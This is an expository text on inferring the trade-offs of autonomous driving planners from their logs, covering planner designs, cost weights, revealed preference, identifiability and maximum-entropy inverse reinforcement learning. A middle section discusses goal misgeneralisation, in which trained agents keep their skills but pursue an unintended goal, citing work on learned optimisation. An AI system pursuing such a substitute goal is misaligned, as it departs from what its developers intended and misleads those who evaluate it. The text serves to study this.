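# Inferring the objectives of autonomous driving planners from their driving logs

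## What a driving planner does and what its logs record

An autonomous vehicle's planner is the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds, updating its choice many times a second. Its designers want it to make progress along the route, give a comfortable ride, keep a safe distance from other road users, and follow traffic rules. These aims often conflict. For example, a car behind a cyclist can wait, which delays it, or pass, which brings it closer to the cyclist.

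Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a reward or cost function from observed behaviour. Roboticists mostly use them to teach robots by example. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) describes a robot that has to cross a city quickly. The robot learns from an expert's routes to prefer roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, rather than copying the expert's turns. The same methods can be applied to the recorded trajectories of a finished planner to find out which trade-offs it makes, and whether they match the developer's account and the planner's code. How well this can work depends on how the planner arrives at a trajectory and how much of that process is recorded in the driving log.

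### One planning cycle

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists the usual chain of modules as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides planning into choosing a route to the destination, a behaviour such as following, yielding or changing lanes, and a trajectory, meaning positions and times for the next few seconds. Each component runs at its own rate and uses the latest output of the others. In Gammelli and colleagues' example of a quadrotor drone, the object detector handles about 30 camera frames a second, the trajectory planner makes about 10 plans a second, and the flight controller that follows the plan runs at about 200 cycles a second.

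*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes PDM-Closed, a planner simple enough to follow from start to finish. It drives in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded real-world driving. One cycle goes as follows.

1. The simulator supplies the position, speed and heading of every road user (on a real car, perception software has to estimate these). The planner predicts that each of them will keep its present speed and direction for eight seconds.
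2. The planner generates 15 candidate trajectories, each four seconds long. They combine five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three lines: the lane centre and one metre to either side of it.
3. It simulates how the low-level controller, which turns a trajectory into steering and acceleration, would actually follow each candidate.
4. It scores each simulated drive for rule compliance, progress and comfort.
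5. It selects the candidate with the highest score. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, an emergency brake replaces it.
6. The controller tracks the chosen trajectory for a moment, new observations arrive, and the planner starts again.

The candidates in the second step come from a car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets the vehicle's acceleration:

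$$\text{acceleration}=a-a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta}-a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

Here $v$ is the current speed, $v_0$ the target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, $s^*$ the safety margin, $a$ the acceleration limit and $\delta$ an exponent. Once the gap shrinks to $s^*$, the formula allows no acceleration. So even before scoring, all 15 candidates tend towards a following distance that the designers picked by hand. Someone who saw only the finished drive could easily attribute that distance to the scoring function.

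The controller also affects what the log records. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, and later planning cycles replace the rest. Ten seconds of recorded driving therefore combine the opening parts of successive plans and may not resemble any single plan. The controller also follows plans imperfectly. When Dauner and colleagues gave the simulator the human driver's recorded trajectory as the plan, the trajectory scored 94 out of 100 with replayed traffic and 80 with reactive traffic. It lost points partly because the controller sometimes drifted off the path.

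### Planners with and without a written cost

PDM-Closed and RACP, a planner for uncertain traffic, both follow an older tradition in which engineers write the scoring function themselves. *RACP* (2024) describes a sampler that picks end states for manoeuvres such as accelerating, yielding or changing lanes, and joins them to the vehicle's present state with smooth curves. It discards the candidates that break fixed constraints and takes the remaining one with the lowest cost. Anyone with access to the code can look up the weights in such a planner. This makes these planners useful for testing IRL, because the inferred weights can be compared with the true ones.

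In many recent planners, a neural network does the scoring. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains nine small networks to rate the proposals of an existing trajectory generator, which is left unchanged. Each network predicts one component of a benchmark score, such as whether the candidate will collide or how much progress it will make. A fixed formula combines the nine predictions, and the vehicle drives the top candidate. The number of candidates varies widely between planners. The paper reports that one generator it uses proposes 20 trajectories and another eight, while the planner in *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) ranks 8,192 stored trajectories plus three that it computes for the scene. The scoring networks often learn from a rule-based teacher, as in *SparseDriveV2* (2026), where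 the teacher grades candidates on safety, progress, comfort and rule compliance. Such a planner may still have a formula with readable weights, but the formula's inputs are a network's estimates, which can be wrong.

A third design uses no cost function at run time. One network takes in sensor data and outputs a single trajectory or direct steering commands. Kapse traces the idea to ALVINN, a small network from 1989 that turned a camera image and laser range data into a steering direction. Li and colleagues remark that a policy with a single output "exposes no alternative against which the chosen behavior can be assessed". A network trained by reinforcement learning had a reward during training, whereas one trained to imitate human drivers minimised only its distance from what the humans did. A cost function inferred from the network's driving can summarise its behaviour, but the software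 contains no cost function for it to match.

Several of the planners with learned scorers are also called "end-to-end", so the label does not identify a planner's design. An analyst needs to know whether the software compares candidates while the car is driving. Mixed systems are also common. Hu and colleagues report that developers mostly limit learned methods to higher-level decisions, such as the choice of manoeuvre, and keep conventional planning underneath as a safety layer.

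### Features, weights and the linear cost

To speak of trade-offs at all one needs numbers. A feature is a number that measures one aspect of a trajectory, and a weight says how much one unit of that feature counts in the cost. One feature for each of the four aims might be:

| Aim | Feature | Measured at each time step as |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Delay | time lost compared with driving at the speed limit |
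| Comfort | Jerk | the squared rate of change of acceleration |
| Safety margin | Closeness | how far the gap to the nearest road user falls below 1.5 metres |
| Rule compliance | Speeding | speed above the limit |

The linear cost multiplies each feature by its weight and adds everything up over the trajectory $\tau$:

$$C(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\sum_{k} w_k\,\phi_k(x_t,u_t)=\sum_k w_k f_k(\tau)$$

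where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ (positions and speeds), $u_t$ the action (steering and acceleration), $\phi_k$ the feature at one step and $f_k$ its total. The planner minimises this cost. Much of the literature writes the same thing as a reward, with the sign reversed, and maximises it.

In the cyclist example, suppose waiting adds six seconds of delay, passing adds one second of delay and two units of closeness, and the other features are equal. Passing has the lower weighted sum if $2w_{\text{close}}<5w_{\text{delay}}$, that is, if a unit of closeness counts for less than two and a half seconds of delay. Doubling both weights would not change which option has the lower sum, so the trade-off depends only on their ratio.

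Gammelli and colleagues give the standard definitions of three more terms from the theory of sequential decisions. A policy is a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each possible action. The transition dynamics are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards or costs count relative to immediate ones.

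Real cost functions resemble the formula above but are more complicated. The one in *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) adds up weighted terms such as jerk and acceleration for sideways motion, does the same for forward motion, and then weights the two subtotals and an obstacle term. The effective weight on sideways jerk is therefore the product $k_{lat}k_j$. If an engineer doubled one of these weights, halved the other, and adjusted the neighbouring weights to match, the car would drive the same way, so its behaviour can reveal at best the product.

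A bigger complication is that some scores are not sums. NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests planned trajectories in simulation against logged traffic, uses the following formula in its second version, and the scorer that Li and colleagues built applies it directly to choose what to drive:

$$\text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\times\frac{5\,(\text{EP}+\text{TTC})+2\,(\text{LK}+\text{HC}+\text{EC})}{16}$$

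The four factors in front of the fraction stand for no at-fault collision, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. A zero in any of them makes the whole score zero, so no amount of progress makes up for running a red light. The fraction is a weighted average of progress (EP), time-to-collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two comfort measures (HC and EC). Losing 0.4 of the progress score lowers the average as much as failing lane keeping outright, since $5\times0.4=2\times1$. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) compares this version of the benchmark with the first, which had only the collision and drivable-area factors in front and gave driving direction and traffic lights no weight in the total. Two scorers built to "do well on NAVSIM" could therefore reward rather different driving.

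### What a log may hold

A published dataset or a roadside camera gives an outsider the path of the vehicle, the paths of the vehicles around it and perhaps a map. This is enough to compute the four features in the table, but not every feature that planners use. For example, the cost function in *A Dynamic Motion Planning Framework for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (2019) penalizes departing too far from the previous plan, which an outsider never sees. The trajectories may also come from human drivers, as they do in nuPlan's recordings, so weights inferred from them reflect the drivers' objectives rather than a planner's.

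The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes that involve automated driving systems or partial driver assistance. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* contains the current rules, in force since 16 June 2025. According to NHTSA's supporting statement, companies must update certain items when new information comes in, including whether the system was engaged, what the vehicle was doing before the crash, what data exist, and a written narrative. None of these items provides a trajectory or a set of candidate trajectories, but the information on what data exist may help the agency decide what to request.

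A United Nations regulation on automated driving systems may lead to more detailed records. The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted it in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks such rules. The regulation requires vehicles to carry a data storage system so that safety-relevant data are available for oversight (UN News, 2026). One proposal during the drafting would have required camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs). Such images could show one hard choice in detail but would capture few of the thousands of ordinary choices that reveal how a planner usually weighs its aims.

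The developer can log nearly everything, including the objects that the software perceived and the motions it predicted for them, the candidates it rejected and their scores, the settings in force, and any messages from remote staff who advised the vehicle. The Robot Operating System, a framework that Gammelli and colleagues call the de facto standard in robotics, makes this kind of logging easy. Its components publish messages on named channels, and a recorder can listen to any channel without changes to the component that publishes on it. But if a planner compares its candidates internally and publishes only the one it selects, the recorder can't capture the others. Developers have a reason not to publish them all, because 8,195 candidates per cycle at ten cycles a second would come to more than 80,000 scored trajectories every second.

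Settings that are easy to overlook can change how a planner drives. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that two versions of a planner that drove without cameras often chose to stand still. Setting every weight in the selection step to zero except the one on progress, without retraining the scoring networks, raised the driving score on a simulated benchmark from 0.5 to 11.6 for one version and from 26.6 to 34.7 for the other. An analyst who had the trained networks but not that setting would wrongly believe that comfort and time-to-collision influenced the selection.

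### From recorded choices to trade-offs

The case for reading a planner's trade-offs off its log can be put as an argument with four premises.

1. The planner behaves as if it minimises some cost.
2. The features that the analyst has chosen can express that cost.
3. The log contains situations in which the aims conflict.
4. The analyst knows what the planner perceived and which options it had.

Therefore the weights that IRL infers are the planner's trade-offs.

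The first premise is almost literally true of the selection step in a planner with a written cost or a learned scorer, but it is less true of the whole vehicle. The emergency brake in PDM-Closed overrides the scores, and one configuration in *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* uses a hand-written rule, rather than a cost function, to reverse the car for one second after three seconds of throttle without movement.

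As for the second, a weighted sum can imitate the multiplying factors in NAVSIM's formula only by giving some features very large weights. The scorer in the same paper also rates how well a candidate imitates human driving, which none of the four features in the table measures.

The inference depends heavily on the third premise. On an empty road, driving smoothly at the speed limit is fast, comfortable, safe and legal, so almost any set of positive weights would lead to it. Even a real conflict yields only an inequality. If the car passes the cyclist, we can infer that the planner treats a unit of closeness as less bad than two and a half seconds of delay, but not how much less. Narrowing the range takes many conflicts of different severity. Li and colleagues had a similar problem. Their generators proposed too few candidates near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, so they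 made artificial ones by shifting human trajectories towards the road edge or the vehicle ahead. Ordinary traffic can also fail to reveal how a planner behaves in difficult situations. PDM-Closed scored 92 to 93 on the standard nuPlan test but only 42% on the rare situations assembled for *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024).

Outsiders can satisfy the fourth premise less often than the others. Dauner and colleagues removed parts of PDM-Closed one at a time and measured its score in reactive traffic. The score fell from 92 to 89 without the sideways offsets, to 88 without the range of target speeds, and to 86 without predictions of other road users' motion. The driving changed each time because the options or the predictions had changed, while the priorities in the scoring function stayed the same. The full version never changes lanes because all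 15 candidates follow the same lane, but a log of its drives would look like that of a planner that heavily penalizes lane changes.

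## Stated, encoded and revealed objectives

The first premise of that argument was that the planner behaves as if it minimises some cost function. Testing this premise requires separating three things that people call a planner's objective.

- The stated objective is what the developer says the planner should achieve, in documents, safety claims or public statements.
- The encoded objective is the cost function, training reward and rules that engineers wrote into the planner or used to train it.
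- The revealed objective is the cost function that best accounts for the planner's recorded choices. It depends on the log, on the features the analyst allows and on what the analyst assumes about how the planner chooses, so two analysts can infer different revealed objectives for one planner.

A developer might say that its car gives cyclists plenty of room, but not specify how much delay the car should accept to do so. The code might set a penalty of three for each unit of closeness and one for each second of delay, so that the car should pass a cyclist only if passing saves more than three seconds per unit of closeness. If the log shows the car passing whenever it saves more than two seconds per unit, its driving reveals a ratio of two between the penalties instead of three.

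### From a statement to a set of weights

Many stated objectives are too vague to encode directly. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, requires systems to minimise risk at least as well as a careful and competent human driver. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the regulation introduces two models of such a driver. Engineers who relied on different models could encode different standards, and both standards would leave a good deal out. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) complain that virtual tests of automated vehicles concentrate on avoiding collisions and have no comprehensive way to evaluate driving behaviour.

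Engineers have mostly found the weights by trial and error. *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2018) describes the traditional procedure, drawing on work on Baidu's Apollo driving platform. Engineers tune the cost function on simple scenarios first, then on complicated ones, and adjust the weights or add parameters whenever the planner does badly in a new scenario. Judging a single set of weights takes thousands of scenarios. Some features are also correlated, so engineers can shift weight between them with little visible effect. *Automatic Parameter Tuning of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024) reports that tuning still takes considerable manual effort. It presents an algorithm that automates part of the tuning by adjusting a steering planner's weights until the planner's simulated driving comes close to recorded driving.

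Weights that come out of such a process can be by-products of the tests. An experiment by Fischer, Werling and colleagues, in *Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing*, shows this, although its purpose was to automate the usual practice in which an expert tunes a cost function until the car passes a set of scenario tests. They set four weights by hand for a simulated car that follows another, and generated 40 trajectories with them. Each trajectory yielded two tests: the final gap had to be at least as large as in that trajectory, within one metre, and the final speed at least as high, within half a metre per second. They used half of the scenarios for training and half for validation, and their algorithm searched for weights that passed the training tests.

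| | Hand-set | Starting guess | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety distance | 0.01 | 0.00515 | 0.00467 |
| Desired speed | 4 | 5.41 | 2.15 |
| Acceleration | 0.403 | 1.71 | 0.152 |
| Jerk | 0.009 | 1.96 | 0.2 |
| Training tests passed | all, by construction | 47.5% | 100% |
| Validation tests passed | all, by construction | 55% | 100% |

Only the ratios between weights matter. Relative to the weight on speed, the learned weight on safety distance is within 13% of the hand-set one, but the learned weight on jerk is about 41 times as high. None of the tests measured jerk, and the search stopped as soon as every training test passed, so the final jerk weight probably depends partly on the starting guess. If a company shipped this planner, its code would contain a specific trade-off between comfort and speed that nobody had chosen. An analyst who recovered the jerk weight perfectly from the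 log would learn how the planner makes that trade-off, but very little about what the company wants.

### Policies that do not pursue their training reward

When engineers train a network by reinforcement learning, the encoded objective is a reward that shapes the network during training but isn't used when it drives. The network may have learned a different objective that earned the same reward in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to go to doors or to go to red objects, and its training score is the same either way. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

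*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of such failures and named them goal misgeneralisation. In unfamiliar conditions, the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. In one experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which help against monsters. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are usually still around, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. Late in these longer episodes, trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters, so shields are useless. Although the reward was correct throughout, this agent collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes.

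Similarly, if a driving network's training scenes had a pedestrian waiting at every marked crossing, a reward for yielding to pedestrians could teach it to slow down for road markings. IRL on a log of similar scenes could not distinguish the two objectives, and an analyst who included only a pedestrian feature would report that the network had learned the intended one. The choice of training scenes affects this risk. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared ordinary training on randomly varied grid worlds with methods that select environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. Ordinary training led to misgeneralisation, while the other methods were more robust but did not always find the policy that the theory recommends.

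### Does a planner trained by imitation have an objective?

The encoded objective of a network trained to copy human drivers applies only during training, when the network's output can be compared with a human trajectory. Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure and cannot be settled by its behaviour. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does not perform a search. A network trained by imitation could in principle have learned to search, comparing possible plans by some internal score, but the training does not guarantee this.

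Even so, a cost function may describe the network's driving well. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a way to say how well. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. Their measure is the improvement in prediction, compared with random guessing, that comes from assuming that the system optimises a given utility function with some degree of randomness. In their example a mouse chooses between left and right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Cheese is worth $+1$ and no cheese $-1$, and the model of a noisy optimiser is

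$$P(\text{towards the cheese})=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The best fit is $\beta=\log 2$, which gives exactly 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's actual moves is then $-0.50$, against $-0.69$ for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum. So would a mouse that always avoided it, because the measure ignores the sign.

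An analyst could score an imitation-trained planner in the same way, using a cost function that penalizes delay, jerk, closeness and speeding. The planner might get a middling score, since it learns from many people with different priorities. Fischer and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to three recorded human drives. That set passed 24 of 30 tests derived from 15 other drives, and they doubted that any single set could pass all 30.

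Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They add that goals come at different levels of detail, so a tennis player who wants to win a match may behave just like one who wants to win it by a margin. This is a fair objection to saying that the network "wants" to keep away from cyclists. It matters less to someone who only needs to know how the car will behave around cyclists, provided that the cost function predicts the car's behaviour in scenes it was not fitted to.

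### Producing choices and summarising them

The first premise therefore has a causal reading, in which the cost function is part of the mechanism that produces the choices, and a descriptive reading, in which it summarises the choices, whatever produced them.

Economists make a similar distinction between structural models, which infer the preferences behind people's choices, and reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour without assuming that anyone is rational. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) likens structural models to IRL and reduced-form models to imitation learning. Its example is Denmark's tax on new cars, which had varied so little that past data could not show directly what a cut would do. Researchers instead estimated car buyers' preferences and simulated their choices under other tax rates. This works only if the preferences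 stay the same when the tax changes.

For a planner, the corresponding assumption is that the cost function stays the same when the scene changes. In a planner with a written cost, the code guarantees this for the selection step, so an analyst who has the right weights and features and knows the candidates can predict the choice in a scene unlike any in the log. The analyst can also test the causal reading by changing a weight and checking whether the driving changes as predicted. *Driving on Memory* in effect ran such a test by switching off every weight except the one on progress, and the driving changed. An imitation-trained network has no cost weights to change, and nothing holds the inferred cost fixed when the scene becomes unfamiliar. The descriptive reading still supports predictions for scenes that resemble the logged ones, which may be most of a car's driving, but it gives little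 support for claims about rare emergencies.

### When choices fit any objective at all

The question of when choices fit an objective is older than IRL. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference theory in 1938. *A Rockafellar theorem for cyclically quasi-monotone maps* (2025) describes the basic idea that a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when another costs the same or less has shown a preference for the bundle bought.

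Revealed preferences can contradict one another. Suppose that in the first week an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1, and a shopper buys two apples and one loaf for 5. In the second week the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys one apple and two loaves, again for 5. In each week the other week's basket would have cost only 4, so the shopper preferred each basket to the other. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such cycles of any length if at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the one chosen.

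Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out the main theorem, which Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. For any finite set of purchases $x^t$ at prices $p^t$, GARP holds if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function accounts for all of them. It also holds if and only if there are numbers $u^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$ such that, for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$,

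$$u^s\le u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x^s-x^t)$$

Here $u^t$ is the utility of purchase $t$, and $\lambda^t$ is roughly the value of an extra unit of money at the time. A computer can quickly check whether such numbers exist. For the shopper, the inequalities become $u^2\le u^1-\lambda^1$ and $u^1\le u^2-\lambda^2$. Adding them gives $\lambda^1+\lambda^2\le0$, which is impossible because $\lambda^1$ and $\lambda^2$ must be positive, so no such numbers exist.

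The test also works on machines. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) applies it to a radar that adapts to its surroundings. An observer sends probing signals and records the radar's responses. If the responses pass the test, the observer obtains a set of utility functions that fit them. Even a slightly inconsistent planner would fail, so a graded version may be more useful. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses an index that equals one when choices satisfy GARP and proposes training AI models to raise it. The index is the largest fraction by which all the budgets can be multiplied so that the contradictions disappear. The shopper scores 0.8 because, with a budget of 4 instead of 5, the other week's basket would no longer have been strictly cheaper.

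With a linear cost, contradictory choices are easy to spot. Passing the cyclist in the earlier example implies that $w_{\text{close}}<2.5\,w_{\text{delay}}$. If the same car later accepts a six-second delay to avoid one unit of closeness to a second cyclist, that choice implies $w_{\text{close}}\ge6\,w_{\text{delay}}$, and no positive weights satisfy both inequalities. Either the features omit something, such as the second cyclist being a child, or the planner does not minimise a cost of this form.

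Contradictions are possible here only because the cost function must take a restricted form. Dziewulski and colleagues note that without restrictions a constant utility function fits every dataset, since a consumer who is indifferent between everything might buy anything. Even if a car steers at random, a cost function that assigns 0 to each manoeuvre in its log and 1 to every other manoeuvre in the same situation makes the logged choices the unique best ones. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about the bottle cap, whose objective would be to behave like a bottle cap. Such a cost function fits every logged choice but predicts nothing about the next one. A neural-network cost with enough parameters can approximate it, so a good fit proves little unless the analyst fixed a short list of features beforehand or tested the result on choices left out of the fitting.

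### Separating goals from ways of choosing

Restricting the cost function is not enough to identify the objective from behaviour when the procedure that pursues it is also unknown. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the result of a reward function $R$ and a procedure $p$ that turns a reward into a policy. (The paper calls this procedure a "planner", in a different sense from the driving software.) An observer sees only the policy $\pi=p(R)$. Even complete knowledge of the policy does not determine a unique pair, because for any reward there is some procedure that turns it into $\pi$.

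Suppose a car regularly passes cyclists with 80 centimetres to spare. Its planner may give closeness a low weight in its cost function and minimise that function well. It may give closeness a high weight but minimise the function badly, for instance because it predicts the cyclist's path poorly. Or its cost function may favour near misses, and its procedure may reliably pick the worst option by that function. Logs of more driving in more places would not help identify the right explanation, since each can account for all of the driving.

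One would naturally choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue that this favours the wrong answers. Any pair that yields $\pi$ contains enough information to generate $\pi$, so it can't be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. But three absurd pairs take hardly any information beyond $\pi$:

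- a reward of zero everywhere, with a procedure that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward;
- a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 otherwise, with a procedure that takes the highest immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a procedure that takes the lowest.

These are therefore among the simplest explanations. A sensible account of a person's goals and biases needs much more detail about which mistakes the person makes and how large they are. Simplicity also cannot distinguish any pair of reward and procedure from the same pair with both signs reversed.

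Parts of this argument are open to dispute. Program length depends on the programming language, so the paper has to assume a "reasonable" one. It argues only informally that sensible explanations are complex, and calls this a conjecture. But the basic point that behaviour alone does not determine the pair depends on neither the choice of language nor the conjecture. The paper concludes that anyone who infers preferences must make assumptions about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake. IRL methods do this when they assume that the agent chooses well apart from random noise. Formal results on IRL show that other ambiguities remain even when that assumption is true.

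A planner's developer, and anyone with the same access, can often replace this assumption with knowledge, while for a human driver it remains an assumption. The code of PDM-Closed, for instance, shows that it picks the highest-scoring candidate. Knowing the procedure $p$ rules out both the mirror-image explanation and the procedure that ignores its reward. The training record shows which rewards and scenes a network was trained on, and therefore which substitute goals training could not have ruled out. In a simulator, engineers can also replay a scene with one thing changed, such as removing the pedestrian from a marked crossing.

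This reply helps little when an outsider has only a trajectory log, because they face almost the same problem that Armstrong and Mindermann started with. It also helps less when a single network turns sensor data into a trajectory, because the network's code describes a long series of multiplications with no labelled division into a goal and a way of pursuing it. Some researchers try to detect goals from a network's internal activity, but Rajcic and Søgaard argue that these methods have the same difficulty distinguishing one goal from a slightly more specific one. The driving log is still useful to someone who has the code, since only the driving shows what all the components do together, such as the following distance that PDM-Closed keeps.

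### A planner that brakes late

Some planners start with a rough trajectory and improve it step by step until time runs out. Suppose such a planner approaches a queue of stopped cars. Under its encoded cost, a plan that starts braking 60 metres before the queue costs 10, and one that starts at 40 metres costs 14. On most approaches, the optimiser begins with a plan that brakes late and has only reached the 40-metre plan when time runs out, so the car brakes at 40 metres. An analyst who assumes that the planner minimises its cost will infer that the cost gives less weight to closeness, or more to delay, than it does in the code.

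On the causal reading this is a mistake. The planner's own cost function scores the earlier braking as better, and with more time the car would have braked earlier. Armstrong and Mindermann point out more generally that failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that the failure was desired. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar idea to measure goal-directedness. It compares an agent's performance with what the agent could have achieved by fully using its capabilities, so an agent with poor abilities can still count as fully directed at its goal. For planners, Fan and colleagues propose measuring the difference in reward between the optimal trajectory and the one the planner generated. Here the optimiser caused that difference, which is 4.

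Engineers with access to the planner can test whether the time limit caused the late braking by replaying the scene with a longer limit. If the car now brakes at 60 metres, the cause was the optimiser stopping too early. If it still brakes at 40 metres, they should look at the cost function or at what the planner perceived. A log may also help distinguish these causes, because an optimiser probably needs more time in crowded scenes. Braking that gets later as the number of nearby road users grows would therefore suggest the time limit, whereas a low weight on closeness should delay braking on quiet roads as well.

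The driver in front is at the same risk whether the planner brakes late because it runs out of computing time or because it gives closeness a low weight, so a descriptive summary of how the car drives should include the late braking. The summary should not call late braking the planner's preference, because the two explanations lead to different predictions. A faster computer would fix the problem in the first case but not in the second. Preferences are harder to identify if engineers tuned the weights with the time limit in place. They may have noticed the late braking in scenario tests and raised the weight on closeness until the car passed. The encoded weight would then be higher than the trade-off they intended, while the weight inferred from the driving might be closer to it. If they saw the late braking and decided it was acceptable, it reflects their preference rather than the planner's.

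## How weights are inferred from recorded trajectories

An analyst cannot separate goals from mistakes using behaviour alone, so every IRL method has to assume something about how drivers make mistakes. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that a trajectory's probability falls exponentially with its cost, so a driver usually picks low-cost trajectories and occasionally a high-cost one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the method and used it to learn the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from GPS records. An analyst can apply much the same procedure to a planner's log.

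### The maximum-entropy model

The procedure has five steps.

1. Cut the log into segments of a few seconds, about as long as the planner's own plans.
2. For each segment, generate alternatives: other trajectories that the car could have driven from the same position and speed.
3. Compute the features of the recorded trajectory and of every alternative.
4. Choose starting weights, for example zero, and use them to give each trajectory a cost and a probability.
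5. Compare the average features that these probabilities imply with the averages in the log, and adjust the weights until the two agree.

With the linear cost $C(\tau)=\sum_k w_k f_k(\tau)$, the probability of a trajectory is

$$P(\tau\mid w)=\frac{e^{-C(\tau)}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau'}e^{-C(\tau')}$$

The sum $Z$, known as the partition function, runs over the recorded trajectory and all its alternatives, and makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal costs are equally likely. If one trajectory's cost is one unit higher than another's, it is about 37% as likely, since $e^{-1}\approx0.37$.

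The exponential form follows from the principle of maximum entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues take from E. T. Jaynes's 1957 work. They require the model's average features to match the driver's. Many distributions over trajectories usually meet this requirement, and most of them favour some trajectories for reasons unrelated to the features. The principle selects the distribution that adds no such preferences, which has the exponential form.

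The formula is exact when each action has one predictable outcome. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. The predictable case applies to PDM-Closed within each planning cycle, because it uses a single prediction of how other road users will move.

### Why the weights move until the features match

The best weights are those that make the recorded choices most probable. For $N$ segments with recorded trajectories $\tau_i$, the average log-likelihood is

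$$L(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(\tau_i\mid w)=-\sum_k w_k\bar f_k-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log Z_i(w)$$

where $\bar f_k$ is the average of feature $k$ in the log. To find out how $L$ changes with one weight, differentiate both terms. The first gives $-\bar f_k$. For the second,

$$-\frac{\partial\log Z_i}{\partial w_k}=\frac{\sum_{\tau'}f_k(\tau')\,e^{-C(\tau')}}{Z_i(w)}=\sum_{\tau'}P_i(\tau'\mid w)\,f_k(\tau')$$

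which is the value of the feature that the model expects in segment $i$. Averaged over the segments, this gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}=\mathbb{E}_w[f_k]-\bar f_k$$

The gradient is the expected feature value minus the observed value. If the model's expected delay is greater than the delay in the log, the planner must penalize delay more than the current weight implies, so the weight should go up. In papers that use rewards instead of costs, the gradient has the opposite sign, observed minus expected.

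The log-likelihood has no false peaks where the search could get stuck, because its curvature is minus the variance of the features among the alternatives and so is never positive. A segment whose alternatives all have the same delay provides no information about the weight on delay.

### An example with three trajectories

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist in 100 similar situations, and each time it has three options.

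| Trajectory | Delay | Closeness | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass at once | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| B: slow down, then pass with more room | 1 | 1 | 58 |
| C: wait behind the cyclist | 3 | 0 | 21 |

The average delay in the log is $(58\times1+21\times3)/100=1.21$ seconds, and the average closeness is also 1.21 units. When both weights are zero, each trajectory has probability one third, so the expected value of each feature is $(0+1+3)/3\approx1.33$. The gradient is $1.33-1.21\approx0.12$ for both weights, so both should rise. The table shows the result of raising the weights by four times the gradient at each step. The two weights stay equal because the numbers are symmetric.

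| Step | Each weight | Probability of B | Probability of A and of C | Expected delay and closeness | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
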